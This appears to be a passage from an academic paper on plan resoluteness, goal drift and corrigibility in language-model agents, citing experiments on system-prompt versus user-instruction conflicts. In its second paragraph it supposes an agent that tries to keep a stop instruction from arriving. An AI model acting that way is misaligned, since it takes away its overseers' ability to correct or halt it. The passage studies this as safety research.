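If Thorstad is right about requests, a good reason to abandon a plan is either new information about its consequences or an instruction from someone entitled to give it. An email complaining about the fund's returns is neither if the system prompt already puts emissions first. Messages that could be either pressure or correction are harder to judge. Menon and colleagues gave models a user instruction that contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the user. Which model behaved better depends on whether the user had the authority to change the goal.

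A designer can write an exception into the plan, as in "reduce emissions unless an authorised person tells you to stop". An agent that is resolute about this plan will stop when told to, even if by then it would rather go on. A sophisticated agent that expects to prefer going on may try to prevent the instruction from arriving. Resoluteness could therefore make an agent easier to correct, provided it is resolute about the whole plan, including the exception. Language models may not meet this condition, because the exception is one more sentence in the prompt, and several of the models that inherited a drifting portfolio could state their goal but failed to act on it.
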